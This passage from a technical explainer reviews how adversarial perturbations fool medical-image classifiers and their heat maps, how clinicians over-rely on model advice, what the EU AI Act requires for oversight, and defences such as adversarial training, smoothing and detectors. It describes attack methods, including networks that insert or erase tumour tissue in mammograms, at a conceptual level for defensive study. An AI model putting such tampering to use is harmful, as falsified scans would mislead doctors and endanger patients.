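It is unclear whether doctors rely on the model's certainty. In the last phase of their trial, Chanda and colleagues showed clinicians how certain the model was. The clinicians' average trust score was 6.95 when the model was confident and 6.96 when it was uncertain. Their confidence in their own diagnoses differed only slightly, at 7.82 and 7.69 respectively.

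Low confidence therefore hardly worked as a warning in this trial, so its absence may not explain many missed errors. High confidence probably does more harm in clinics that double-check only low-confidence cases, because doctors there never see the confident wrong predictions.

### One heat map and nothing to compare it with

Reviewers normally see only one attribution map, but detecting fragility requires comparing the maps from before and after the input change. Anyone can see that a map is wrong if the highlighted region has moved from a truck to a cloud, as in the example by Ghorbani and colleagues. If the region moves from one patch of suspicious tissue to another, each map may look reasonable by itself.

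Seeing a second explanation might make reviewers more critical. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In one, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis instead of the usual single prediction. Their diagnoses became more accurate and their trust in the model better calibrated.

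The study was small, and its method would not detect attribution fragility. The method gives doctors evidence for and against a diagnosis, but only for one version of the image, so it cannot show that a nearly identical version would produce a different attribution map. It might still help doctors notice a wrong prediction, because they have to consider the alternative.

### Why a plausible map is persuasive

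A wrong prediction can come with an ordinary-looking saliency map. The map shows which parts of the input the model relied on, but reviewers have to guess what information the model used there, so they may take a plausible map as proof that the prediction is right.

Chanda and colleagues give the example of a model that diagnoses melanoma and highlights the lower left of a mole. A dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature there will assume that the model used it. But the same region might contain a ruler or a surgical skin marking, and the model might have used that instead. The dermatologist has attributed their own medical reasoning to the model, which is a form of confirmation bias.

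The clinicians in the trial also trusted the model more when they agreed with it, giving an average trust score of 7.55 when their diagnosis matched the model's and 4.8 when it did not. This is sensible if the clinician is usually right, but it means they were least suspicious when they and the model made the same mistake.

### Can radiologists spot an altered mammogram?

Zhou and colleagues tested an attack that changes the tissue a radiologist would use to make the diagnosis, rather than adding invisible noise. An expert therefore cannot catch it just by reading the image correctly.

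The researchers had 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women, 366 of whom had biopsy-proven cancer. They trained one network to detect cancer, a second to insert cancerous-looking tissue into negative mammograms, and a third to remove cancerous tissue from positive ones. The table shows how the detector performed on the test images and on altered copies of those it had classified correctly.

| Original image | Test images | Classified correctly | Altered copies that fooled the model |
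|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 74 | 44 (59.5%) | 42 of 44 (95.5%) |
| No cancer | 364 | 319 (87.6%) | 209 of 319 (65.5%) |
| All | 438 | 363 (82.9%) | 251 of 363 (69.1%) |

The 69.1% figure measures danger to patients more than it measures the model's sensitivity to small changes. If a network removes every visible sign of a tumour, "no cancer" is the correct reading of the altered image, so even a radiologist who reads it perfectly would misdiagnose the patient, as the model does. The only protection is to notice that the image has been altered.

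Five breast-imaging specialists, four attending radiologists and a fellow with less than a year of experience in the field, tried to tell real mammograms from altered ones. They labelled each image as real, not real or unsure. They first judged 436 images, half of them altered, without knowing the proportion.

They then had a training session with 100 examples. Each showed, side by side, a real mammogram, its altered copy and the difference between the two, with no further guidance. Afterwards they judged 440 new images, again half real and half altered.

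| Reader (years of experience) | Altered images identified, before → after training | Real images recognised, before → after training | Overall accuracy, before → after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% | 61% → 58% |
| 2 (13) | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% | 58% → 57% |
| 3 (12) | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% | 67% → 75% |
| 4 (7) | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% | 82% → 82% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% | 53% → 46% |

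Before training, the radiologists identified between 29% and 71% of the altered images. Neither experience nor effort predicted who would do well. The two readers who spent the most time, Readers 2 and 5, had the lowest overall accuracy.

The five readers' average accuracy was 64% both before and after training. Zhou and colleagues conclude that training helped the more experienced readers identify altered images, but only Reader 3 clearly became better at telling altered images from real ones. Reader 2 identified 14 percentage points more of the altered images but recognised 16 points fewer of the real ones, which suggests that this reader had become more willing to call any image fake. A longer course with feedback might work better.

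False alarms are a serious obstacle to using this kind of check in a hospital. In an earlier session, the five readers judged 100 mammograms without knowing that all of them were real. Three of the readers recognised only 53% to 60% of the images as real.

Even Reader 4, the best of the group, wrongly suspected 6% of the real images in the first mixed session. If one mammogram in 1,000 were altered, a reader with Reader 4's rates would suspect about 60 real images and have about a 70% chance of catching the altered one, so only about one suspicious image in 85 would be altered. Zhou and colleagues consider such false alarms relatively tolerable because missing an attack is worse. That seems optimistic unless attacks are common or a second check takes very little effort.

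Radiologists could detect more or fewer altered mammograms in clinical work than in this experiment. A hospital radiologist can compare a mammogram with earlier scans, clinical notes and another view of the same breast, so an attacker might have to alter several images consistently. But the readers in the experiment were asked whether each image was real, which radiologists do not normally consider. The readers also did not diagnose the images, so the study cannot show how many altered mammograms would have led to a wrong diagnosis.

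### Do explanations help reviewers catch wrong predictions?

The following trials show how people respond to wrong predictions or bad explanations, which is relevant whatever caused them. None of the trials perturbed the inputs. Some tested ordinary model errors or deliberately biased models, and one replaced good explanations with faulty ones.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) ran the largest test of biased predictions in chest X-rays, a randomised trial described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In the trial, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' respiratory failure. All saw a model's predictions, and half also saw heat maps.

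Without a model, the clinicians were about 73% accurate. Predictions from a reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heat maps. Each clinician also saw three cases involving models that the researchers had trained to be biased, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a summary on a US government patient-safety site.

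The biased models reduced clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and showing heat maps did not correct this. One model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. Clinicians are unlikely to catch more errors when the map highlights a plausible area of the lungs.

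Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians first have to understand what a heat map shows. Chanda and colleagues tried to remove that difficulty with a system that labeled the signs it detected, in terms dermatologists already use, and outlined each one on the mole. The 116 clinicians in the trial first diagnosed images without the model, then with its diagnosis, and finally with both its diagnosis and its explanation.

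| Measure | Alone | With diagnosis | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the model | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the model was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The model's diagnosis clearly improved accuracy, but the further gain from the explanation was not statistically significant. Trust in the model rose by 17.5%, and the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12.3%. Agreement with wrong predictions also rose, but not significantly. The confidence interval ran from a 1.2-point fall to a 10.9-point rise, so the trial cannot rule out that explanations made over-reliance noticeably worse.

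How much the explanations help or harm may also depend on the clinician. Those with more experience of dermoscopy, the technique used to examine the moles, gained slightly more from the explanations. The group whose accuracy fell most said they rarely performed dermoscopy.

A trial with 35 neurosurgeons, which Ud Din and colleagues rate as one of the more reliable, gave a similar result. Each surgeon read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's ordinary predictions, and 88.5% with SmoothGrad maps added to those predictions. The maps' added benefit was about seven of the 875 readings and was not statistically significant. The maps did change some decisions, but 31% of those changes were wrong.

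Ud Din and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Heat maps did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions, even when accompanied by numerical information about the findings. The researchers designed the maps by hand, so the result concerns how people respond to heat maps more than the quality of any attribution method. In a separate eye-tracking study, doctors did not look at the explanations more when the model's advice was unsafe.

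Explanations can also have no effect. When an emergency department gave 45 physicians a model's predictions and Grad-CAM maps for chest X-rays during routine work, the physicians did not change their diagnoses. This protects patients from the model's mistakes, but they also gain nothing when the model is right.

Evidence on over-reliance is scarce. Only six of the 51 studies in the review explicitly tested whether explanations made decisions safer. Two found that they did, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, ten clinicians followed the model 86% of the time. The review describes this figure as compliance on deliberately misclassified cases in one place and across all explanation formats in another, so it may not measure over-reliance alone.

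### What happens when only the explanation is wrong?

An experiment on insulin doses comes closest to showing how attribution fragility might affect a doctor. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) worked with a model that recommends doses for hospital patients. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases, and the researchers compared their choices with an expert panel's.

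The clinicians' average error was 1.14 units without the model, 1.01 with its recommended dose, and 0.89 with the dose and an explanation. Adding the explanation did not significantly reduce the error compared with showing the dose alone. Average confidence rose at each step, from 7.18 to 7.79 and then 8.49 out of 10.

In another ten cases, the researchers kept the recommended dose but secretly replaced the explanation. They shuffled the features and their contributions, and experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations described a rare but plausible situation. The system became less helpful and sometimes harmful, especially for junior doctors.

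As in an attack on a heat map, the recommendation stayed the same while its explanation became wrong. The clinicians did not ignore the bad explanations, but the measure of benefit combined the accuracy of the dose with the doctor's confidence. Some of the decline could reflect lower confidence, which is a reasonable response to an explanation that makes no medical sense. The experiment did not test wrong explanations that do make medical sense, which a perturbation could also produce.

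### When do explanations help?

Some trials do report better decisions. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), three radiologists reviewed 912 CT images with and without Grad-CAM maps. With the maps, their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. The paper notes that the radiologists always viewed the scans without the maps first, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same images again.

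*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes another success, but the researchers included only cases where the model's advice was correct. In such a trial, anything that makes people follow the model more often improves their accuracy.

The same problem can affect trials that do include errors. Suppose a doctor chooses between two diagnoses with help from a model that is right 90% of the time. An explanation makes the doctor 5 percentage points more likely to agree with the model, whether the model is right or wrong. The doctor gains 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points from the cases the model gets right and loses 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points from the others, so accuracy rises by 4 points. If an attacker makes the model wrong every time, the same explanation reduces accuracy by 5 points. Researchers have to report results separately for correct and incorrect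 predictions to show whether an explanation helps people catch errors.

Explanations that require a comparison look more promising than heat maps. In one study reviewed by Ud Din and colleagues, the accuracy of 16 clinicians rose from 78.8% to 80.9% when they saw similar past cases, without signs of complacency. The improvement is small, and most studies in the review had ten or fewer participants. A perturbation might also change which cases the software selects, as it did with influence functions.

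The wording of the advice can also matter. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to respond to calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Participants could send medical help or, if they thought the caller might become violent, contact the police. Some received advice from a language model that the researchers had biased against African-American and Muslim men.

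Without advice, neither clinicians nor non-experts showed racial or religious bias in their decisions. Among clinicians who received recommendations from the biased model on which kind of help to send, the odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. Among clinicians who instead saw only a flag on calls that the model classified as at risk of violence, these differences disappeared. Non-experts responded similarly.

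A flag leaves the decision to the reviewer, but it can weaken the effect of good advice. An unbiased recommendation to call the police multiplied clinicians' odds of calling by 2.74, compared with 1.57 for an unbiased flag. This trial tested biased advice about written summaries that participants could assess for themselves. A flag would probably help less with a risk score that no one can check.

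### What does EU law require?

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight and technical robustness for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring and AI safety components for robot-assisted surgery among its examples of these systems.

Article 14 covers oversight. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page says that the people responsible must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

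- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and detect anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much, which the law calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the available interpretation tools
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system safely.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from some biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as law enforcement. It has no such rule for diagnosis or credit.

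The trials above suggest that awareness and interpretation tools may not be enough. Clinicians who have a heat map and the power to overrule a model can still accept its mistakes. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address how design and context cause over-reliance. The hotline experiment supports this concern, since changing only the wording of the advice changed how people used it.

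Compliance is also hard to measure. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) cites effective oversight as an example of a requirement that traditional compliance tests cannot easily address. A hospital could insert known errors and count how many its reviewers accept, but Article 14 sets no acceptable rate.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems themselves to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). The European Commission's *Article 15* page summarises the robustness duty as resilience to errors, inconsistencies and faults. Ordinary variation seems to fall under robustness, while adversarial perturbations come under cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) makes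 a similar distinction between natural and adversarial changes to inputs.

The cybersecurity paragraph, which the law firm activemind.legal reproduces, requires, where appropriate, measures against adversarial examples. It defines these as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". A perturbation that changes only the heat map may not fit this definition, because the prediction is still correct. The paragraph also requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's "use, outputs or performance". This could cover changes to the heat map if it counts as an output.

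These duties do not apply yet. Lawmakers postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the law, which include credit scoring. The date for high-risk AI in regulated products covered by Annex I is 2 August 2028. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

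## What reduces the sensitivity, and at what cost?

A remedy can protect a prediction without protecting its explanation, or the reverse. The linear model with 10,000 inputs has a gradient map that never changes, but its predictions are easy to flip. In the lung example, the map flips while the score stays the same. A developer choosing a remedy therefore has to consider which of the two it protects, as well as its drawbacks.

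### Training on altered images

Adversarial training shows the model altered images during training, along with the correct answers. Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss L(x, y; θ), where y is the correct label for x. Adversarial training instead solves

min over θ of the average of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ)].

The inner maximum is an attack that searches for the most damaging change δ within the budget. The outer minimum adjusts the weights so that the model does well even on the attacked images. Finding the worst δ exactly is infeasible, so the attack takes a few steps along the gradient. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2021) used ten steps for every batch of images, which makes training take roughly ten times as much computation.

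Their analysis suggests why the method can protect explanations too. If each pixel may change by at most a small ε, the worst-case loss is approximately

L(x) + ε Σᵢ |∂L/∂xᵢ| + ½ δ*ᵀHδ*,

where δ* is the worst perturbation and H is the Hessian of the loss. The second term grows with the slopes of the loss and the third with its curvature, so adversarial training pushes both down. This fits the measurements by Paiton and colleagues, in which it moved the decision boundary away from the images and flattened it.

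The main drawback is lower accuracy on unaltered images, because the model has to ignore predictive features that an attacker could reverse, such as the faint texture described earlier.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured the loss of accuracy in 186 adversarially trained classifiers. For each set of photographs, the table shows the most robust model's accuracy on unaltered images and under a standard group of four attacks. The last column shows the average loss of accuracy among models for which Bunzel found a published, ordinarily trained version with exactly the same architecture.

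| Photographs | Budget (grey levels) | Most robust model, unaltered | Most robust model, attacked | Best ordinary model, unaltered | Average loss, same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | 4 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

The last column gives the fairest estimate of the trade-off, because comparing the robust models with the best ordinary ones also reflects differences in design. It may still be too low for the two CIFAR datasets, where about a quarter of the robust models had extra training data.

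The newest of these models dates from 2024, but the trade-off has persisted since. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a modest loss of ordinary accuracy and calls this common in adversarial training. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares its method with nine others from the past five years that were also designed to improve the trade-off.

### Do robust models give doctors better maps?

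Han and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on 191,027 chest X-rays and on two much smaller sets, one of knee MRI slices and one of lung CT images. Standard adversarial training, which changed each pixel by at most ε = 0.005 (about 1.3 grey levels), clearly reduced accuracy on the two small sets. Accuracy fell less on the X-rays.

Han and colleagues traced part of the problem to batch normalisation, which rescales a network's activations using their average and spread over a batch of images. Altered images have different activations from original ones, so a single set of normalisation layers is a compromise between them. They gave each kind of image its own normalisation layers and shared all the other weights. They found no significant difference in accuracy between this dual version and ordinary training.

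Six radiologists then rated gradient maps for 100 images from each set on a scale from 0 (no connection with the disease) to 5 (clear indication of the disease).

| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with dual normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

Simply training on noisier images does not explain this large improvement. In a further test, one radiologist gave average scores of 1.14 and 1.35 to maps from models trained with two levels of random noise, and 2.14 to maps from an adversarially trained model. But even the best maps scored below 3, the score for a definite but partial match with the disease. The radiologists rated how meaningful the maps were, not how stable, and Han and colleagues left open whether the maps improve diagnosis. A more convincing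 map could also make people more likely to believe a wrong prediction.

The claim of equal accuracy also needs some caution. The main X-ray test had only 202 images, and the researchers counted a difference as significant only if p was below 0.001, so they could easily have missed a moderate loss of accuracy. On 22,433 X-rays from another institution, the dual model did slightly worse than the ordinary one for cardiomegaly and two other findings. It was also less accurate and less stable for pneumonia, which appeared in only 2.4% of the training images.

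A hospital would also have to decide which normalisation layers to use. Han and colleagues attribute the preserved accuracy to the layers used for original images and the robustness to those used for altered ones. The hospital does not know in advance whether an image has been altered, so it may not get both benefits.

### Smoothing the explanation

Smoothing changes only how the software calculates the heat map, so the predictions stay exactly as accurate, and as easy to attack, as before. SmoothGrad does this by averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input:

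h(x) = (1/N) Σₖ ∇f(x + ηₖ),

where each ηₖ is random noise with standard deviation σ. In the lung example with σ = 0.1, the noise often makes the right lung the cloudier one. Averaged over many copies, the map at (1.00, 0.99) becomes (0.53, 0.47) instead of (1, 0). When the two inputs swap places, it changes to (0.47, 0.53), a small shift where the plain gradient would flip completely.

*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang et al., 2020) proves that if a model's output never exceeds F in size, its SmoothGrad map changes by at most 2F/σ² per unit of input change, where σ is the standard deviation of the added noise. Doubling σ therefore cuts this limit to a quarter.

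The other approach replaces every ReLU with softplus when calculating the map. A unit's slope then rises gradually instead of jumping from 0 to 1, and it goes from 0.12 to 0.88 over an input range of 4/β. At β = 1,000 that range is 0.004, so a tiny change can still switch a unit on. At β = 1 it is 4, so the same change barely affects the slope. The slope can change no faster than β/4, so a low β keeps curvature low throughout the network.

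Dombrowski and colleagues found that a softplus β of about 1 works well. By lowering β, they recovered the original heat maps from images they had manipulated, for all the explanation methods they tested. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly, but softplus and SmoothGrad were still much harder to manipulate than the unsmoothed methods. Softplus needs one forward and one backward pass, compared with 10 to 50 of each for SmoothGrad.

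The two methods are closely related. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, for a single-layer network, the gradient with softplus equals the average gradient under noise drawn from a particular bell-shaped distribution. In the lung example, softplus with β = 10 gives (0.525, 0.475), almost the same as SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1.

### Does a smoothed map explain the right model?

Wang and colleagues also proved that a SmoothGrad map is the exact gradient of a different model that averages the original model's outputs over the noise. One objection is therefore that the map explains a model no one is using. In the lung example, the real model's score depends only on the left lung, but the smoothed map gives the right lung nearly half the credit. The averaged model also has a different score, 1.05 instead of 1.00.

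How much this matters depends on the question. The averaged model may be a better guide to how the real model scores slightly different images of the same patient, but it is a poor guide to why the real model gave this particular score. The faithfulness tests described earlier disagree in a similar way, with SmoothGrad doing well on one and ranking last on another.

With softplus, the two models can differ much more. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) swapped softplus into a trained ResNet-50, and its accuracy on a ten-class set fell from 77% to 10%, no better than guessing. Its maps became almost perfectly stable. A hospital could keep the original network for its predictions, but the heat maps would then describe a network that could not do the task. A higher β would keep the two models closer together but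 give less protection.

### Training for low curvature

Developers can avoid this mismatch by making the model itself smoother, so that the same network gives the prediction and the explanation. In their later work, Dombrowski and colleagues added a penalty on curvature to the training loss:

L + ζ Σ ‖H‖_F²,

where the sum runs over the training images and ζ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing H in full would take one backward pass for each pixel. They instead multiplied H by a random vector v, which takes about two passes. The squared length of Hv equals ‖H‖_F² on average, so the penalty is right on average even though each estimate is noisy.

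They combined the penalty with softplus and weight decay. They used softplus from the start of training so the network could adapt to it. Weight decay keeps weights small, which limits how sharply the network can curve. With all three, the average correlation between explanation maps before and after adding random noise rose from 0.32 to 0.73 for gradient maps, from 0.53 to 0.82 for integrated gradients, and from 0.91 to 0.98 for layer-wise relevance propagation.

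Moderate settings reduced accuracy little, and weight decay even improved it up to a point. Accuracy dropped sharply when weight decay was too strong, and a very strong curvature penalty or a very low β also reduced accuracy. These tests used random noise on CIFAR-10 images, so they do not show how the network's heat maps would hold up against an attack designed to change them.

Wang and colleagues penalised only the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any perturbation, and tested the resulting network against calculated attacks. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, its heat maps were about as stable under attack as those from an adversarially trained network, and sometimes more so. The penalty took less computation than adversarial training. An older method that directly penalised changes in integrated gradients gave the most stable maps, but took longer to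 train and reduced accuracy more.

A small input change can still flip the prediction of a model with low curvature, such as the linear model. Wang and colleagues argue that penalizing the length of the gradient protects both the prediction and its explanation, because the penalty approximates adversarial training. The penalty makes the score less steep, so an attacker has to change the input more to cross the decision boundary.

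### The effect of a larger learning rate

Mehrpanah and colleagues found a way to get more stable maps with less computation, which is to train with a higher learning rate. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Large steps keep jumping out of narrow valleys in the loss, so training tends to settle where the loss is flatter and small changes to the weights affect it less.

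A loss that is flat with respect to the weights is not guaranteed to be flat with respect to the pixels, but the two are linked because a unit in the first layer computes w·x, and a small change to either w or x shifts that sum. Mehrpanah and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, training with a larger learning rate also gives lower curvature with respect to the input. They assume, among other things, that training has nearly converged and that one ratio involving the network's activations and weights does not fall as the learning rate rises.

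They tested the idea on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. For each image, they searched for the perturbation that changed the direction of the gradient map most while keeping the model's outputs similar. Their sensitivity score runs from about 0 for no change to 2 for a complete reversal.

| Training method | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
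|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Softplus from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Explicit penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

A sensitivity of 0.61 means that the attack turned the map by roughly 35 degrees, and 0.10 means about 6 degrees. For ResNet-50, the larger learning rate did as well as the explicit penalty with about a quarter of the computation. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, already had fairly stable gradient maps, so it had less room for improvement.

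The larger learning rate also raised accuracy by 6 points on both networks, which suggests that the ordinary models were not well tuned. Teams that choose their learning rate for accuracy may already have much of this benefit. All the models were trained from scratch on fairly small sets of images, whereas medical classifiers often start from a network trained on everyday photographs. Mehrpanah and colleagues leave large datasets and pretrained transformers to future work.

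### Why attention maps often do not improve

Some explanations of transformers use attention instead of gradients. Each attention layer assigns a weight to each part of the image, and softmax makes these weights add up to 1. An attention map shows these weights drawn over the image.

With softmax, more weight on one patch always means less on the others. If an attention layer puts all its weight on the first of two patches, an attack could move it all to the second, changing the weights from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a distance of 1.41. If the layer can only produce nearly even weights, an attack might at most change them from (0.55, 0.45) to (0.45, 0.55), a distance of 0.14. Mehrpanah and colleagues proved more generally that the more strongly a layer can concentrate its attention, the further an attack can move the map.

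Larger learning rates tend to concentrate attention, which can make attention maps more fragile even as gradient maps become more stable. The other techniques that improve gradient maps often don't improve attention maps either.

When softmax was replaced with a form of attention whose weights need not add up to 1, the larger learning rate improved attention maps too. This supports the explanation, but the replacement is not yet a practical remedy, because the result depended heavily on the choice of activation function and developers could not reuse the weights of existing transformers.

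### A guarantee for the prediction

All the evidence so far comes from attacks that researchers happened to try, and a better attack might succeed. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee instead. It turns any classifier f into a new classifier g, which adds random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input and returns the class that f chooses most often. As Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, g gives the same answer for every perturbation with a Euclidean norm of up to

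R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Here p_A is a lower limit on how often the winning class comes up, and p_B is an upper limit for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve; for example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

Suppose g answers "pneumothorax" because at least 90% of the noisy copies give that answer and at most 10% give the other. With σ = 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1,

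R = 0.125 × [1.28 − (−1.28)] = 0.32.

The guarantee works because the noisy copies of x and of x + δ overlap heavily when δ is small. Moving the input by 0.1 can lower the 90% vote to 81% at worst, and the vote could fall to 50% only if the input moved by at least 0.32.

The guarantee covers only a small change to an image. On the 320 × 320 radiograph, a norm of 0.32 would allow every pixel to change by 0.001, or a quarter of a grey level. In an 8-bit file, where pixels change in whole grey levels, the guarantee covers a change of one level in about 6,700 of the 102,400 pixels. Covering the usual limit of 8 grey levels at every pixel would require R ≈ 10. Even if 99.9% of the copies agreed, σ would have to be 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white, and that much noise would make any radiograph unreadable.

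Adding more noise extends the guarantee to larger input changes but makes the classifier less accurate. Each prediction also takes many passes through the network. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier g, not the original classifier, and holds only with high probability because developers estimate its vote from a sample of noisy inputs. It does not cover the heat map used to explain the prediction.

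### A guarantee for the heat map

Earlier guarantees for explanations gave one number for the whole image, such as the smallest possible overlap between the top-k pixels before and after a perturbation. Anani and colleagues developed a separate guarantee for each pixel. They calculate a heat map for each of 100 noisy copies of the image, marking the top K% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant. A pixel gets a guarantee if, after allowing for sampling error, it has the same label in more than a share τ of noisy copies. Otherwise the method abstains.

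The guaranteed distance is R = σ × Φ⁻¹(τ). The main experiments used σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, so R = 0.15 × 0.674 ≈ 0.10. On a 224 × 224 colour image with values from 0 to 1, that distance covers a change of one grey level in about 650 of the 150,528 colour values. If every value changed equally, it would cover a change of only about a fifteenth of a grey level in each.

Even at this distance, many familiar methods failed when Anani and colleagues tested 12 methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images. On ResNet-18, almost no pixels had a guarantee with pixel-level maps from the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation. Layer-wise relevance propagation did much better, as did RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records how the score changes. These two also did best overall in tests of whether the maps found the right object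 and whether removing the highlighted pixels lowered the model's confidence.

Methods also had more guaranteed pixels when applied to the last spatial layer, which gives coarser maps. At that layer, however, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation produced almost the same grid pattern for every image. Those maps had very high rates of guaranteed pixels but located objects no better than chance.

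The method requires 100 heat maps for each image. With integrated gradients at 200 gradient evaluations per map, that is 20,000 passes through the network. The guarantee does not cover the predicted class, which would need a separate one.

### Detecting and cleaning altered images

A hospital that cannot retrain its model can check images for alterations before giving them to the model. Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, trained five detectors to tell original lung CT, mammogram and brain MRI images from altered ones. The table shows the accuracy of three of these detectors against one of the attacks, tested on equal numbers of original and altered images. The first figure in each cell is for ε = 0.004, about one grey level, and the second is for ε = 0.008.

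| Detector | CT | Mammogram | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 99.2% → 99.3% | 100% → 100% | 85.8% → 88.4% |
| DenseNet | 98.4% → 99.1% | 98.7% → 100% | 75.8% → 91.7% |
| Random forest | 81.2% → 89.1% | 61.7% → 75.9% | 70.9% → 97.9% |

The detectors did worse on smaller changes, and worse still below one grey level. Training them on smaller changes helped, but only until altered and unaltered images became too similar for the detectors to learn the difference. Joel and colleagues point out that very small changes also fool the classifier less often. This is somewhat reassuring for predictions, but less so for heat maps, which can change a lot even when the prediction stays the same. They did not test attacks on explanations.

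They also compared detection with adversarial training on an equal mix of original and altered images. Without protection, the classifiers were correct about 50% of the time. The table shows the results with each defence.

| Defence | CT | Mammogram | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 75.6% | 76.4% | 74.1% |
| Adversarial training | 75.8% | 66.6% | 87.9% |
| Both | 77.6% | 70.4% | 80.0% |

Combining detection with adversarial training was best only for CT. The comparison also favours detection, because the adversarially trained model had to diagnose every image, while the researchers left out altered images that the detector caught, even though those patients would still need a diagnosis.

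These attacks targeted only the classifier, so the results may overstate how well detection would work against an attacker who knows about the detector. *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning* (Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq, 2024) describes an attack that disguises the latent features of altered X-rays and retinal images to avoid detection.

Ashraf and colleagues instead used an autoencoder to redraw children's chest X-rays without the perturbation before a classifier checked them for pneumonia. The strongest attack reduced accuracy by up to 67%, and the autoencoder improved it by up to 16% against the same type of attack, so much of the loss probably remained. Redrawing can also remove real evidence of disease, as the autoencoder used by Cohen and colleagues seems to have done.

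### Repeating and comparing

A simpler check is to run the model again on slightly noisy copies of the input. Ashraf and colleagues describe MedRDF, which does this with existing medical models. It takes a majority vote over the predictions for these copies and reports a score for how far to trust the result. MedRDF made diagnoses more robust on COVID-19 and skin images without retraining the models.

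But agreement between the copies is weak evidence that a prediction is right. If an attacker has flipped the linear model's answer, random noise of similar size hardly moves the score, so the model would give the same wrong answer for every copy. Even with much more noise, most of the answers would still be wrong. Voting can correct a deep network only if the region around the altered image that the network assigns to the wrong class is small enough for the noise to reach past it.

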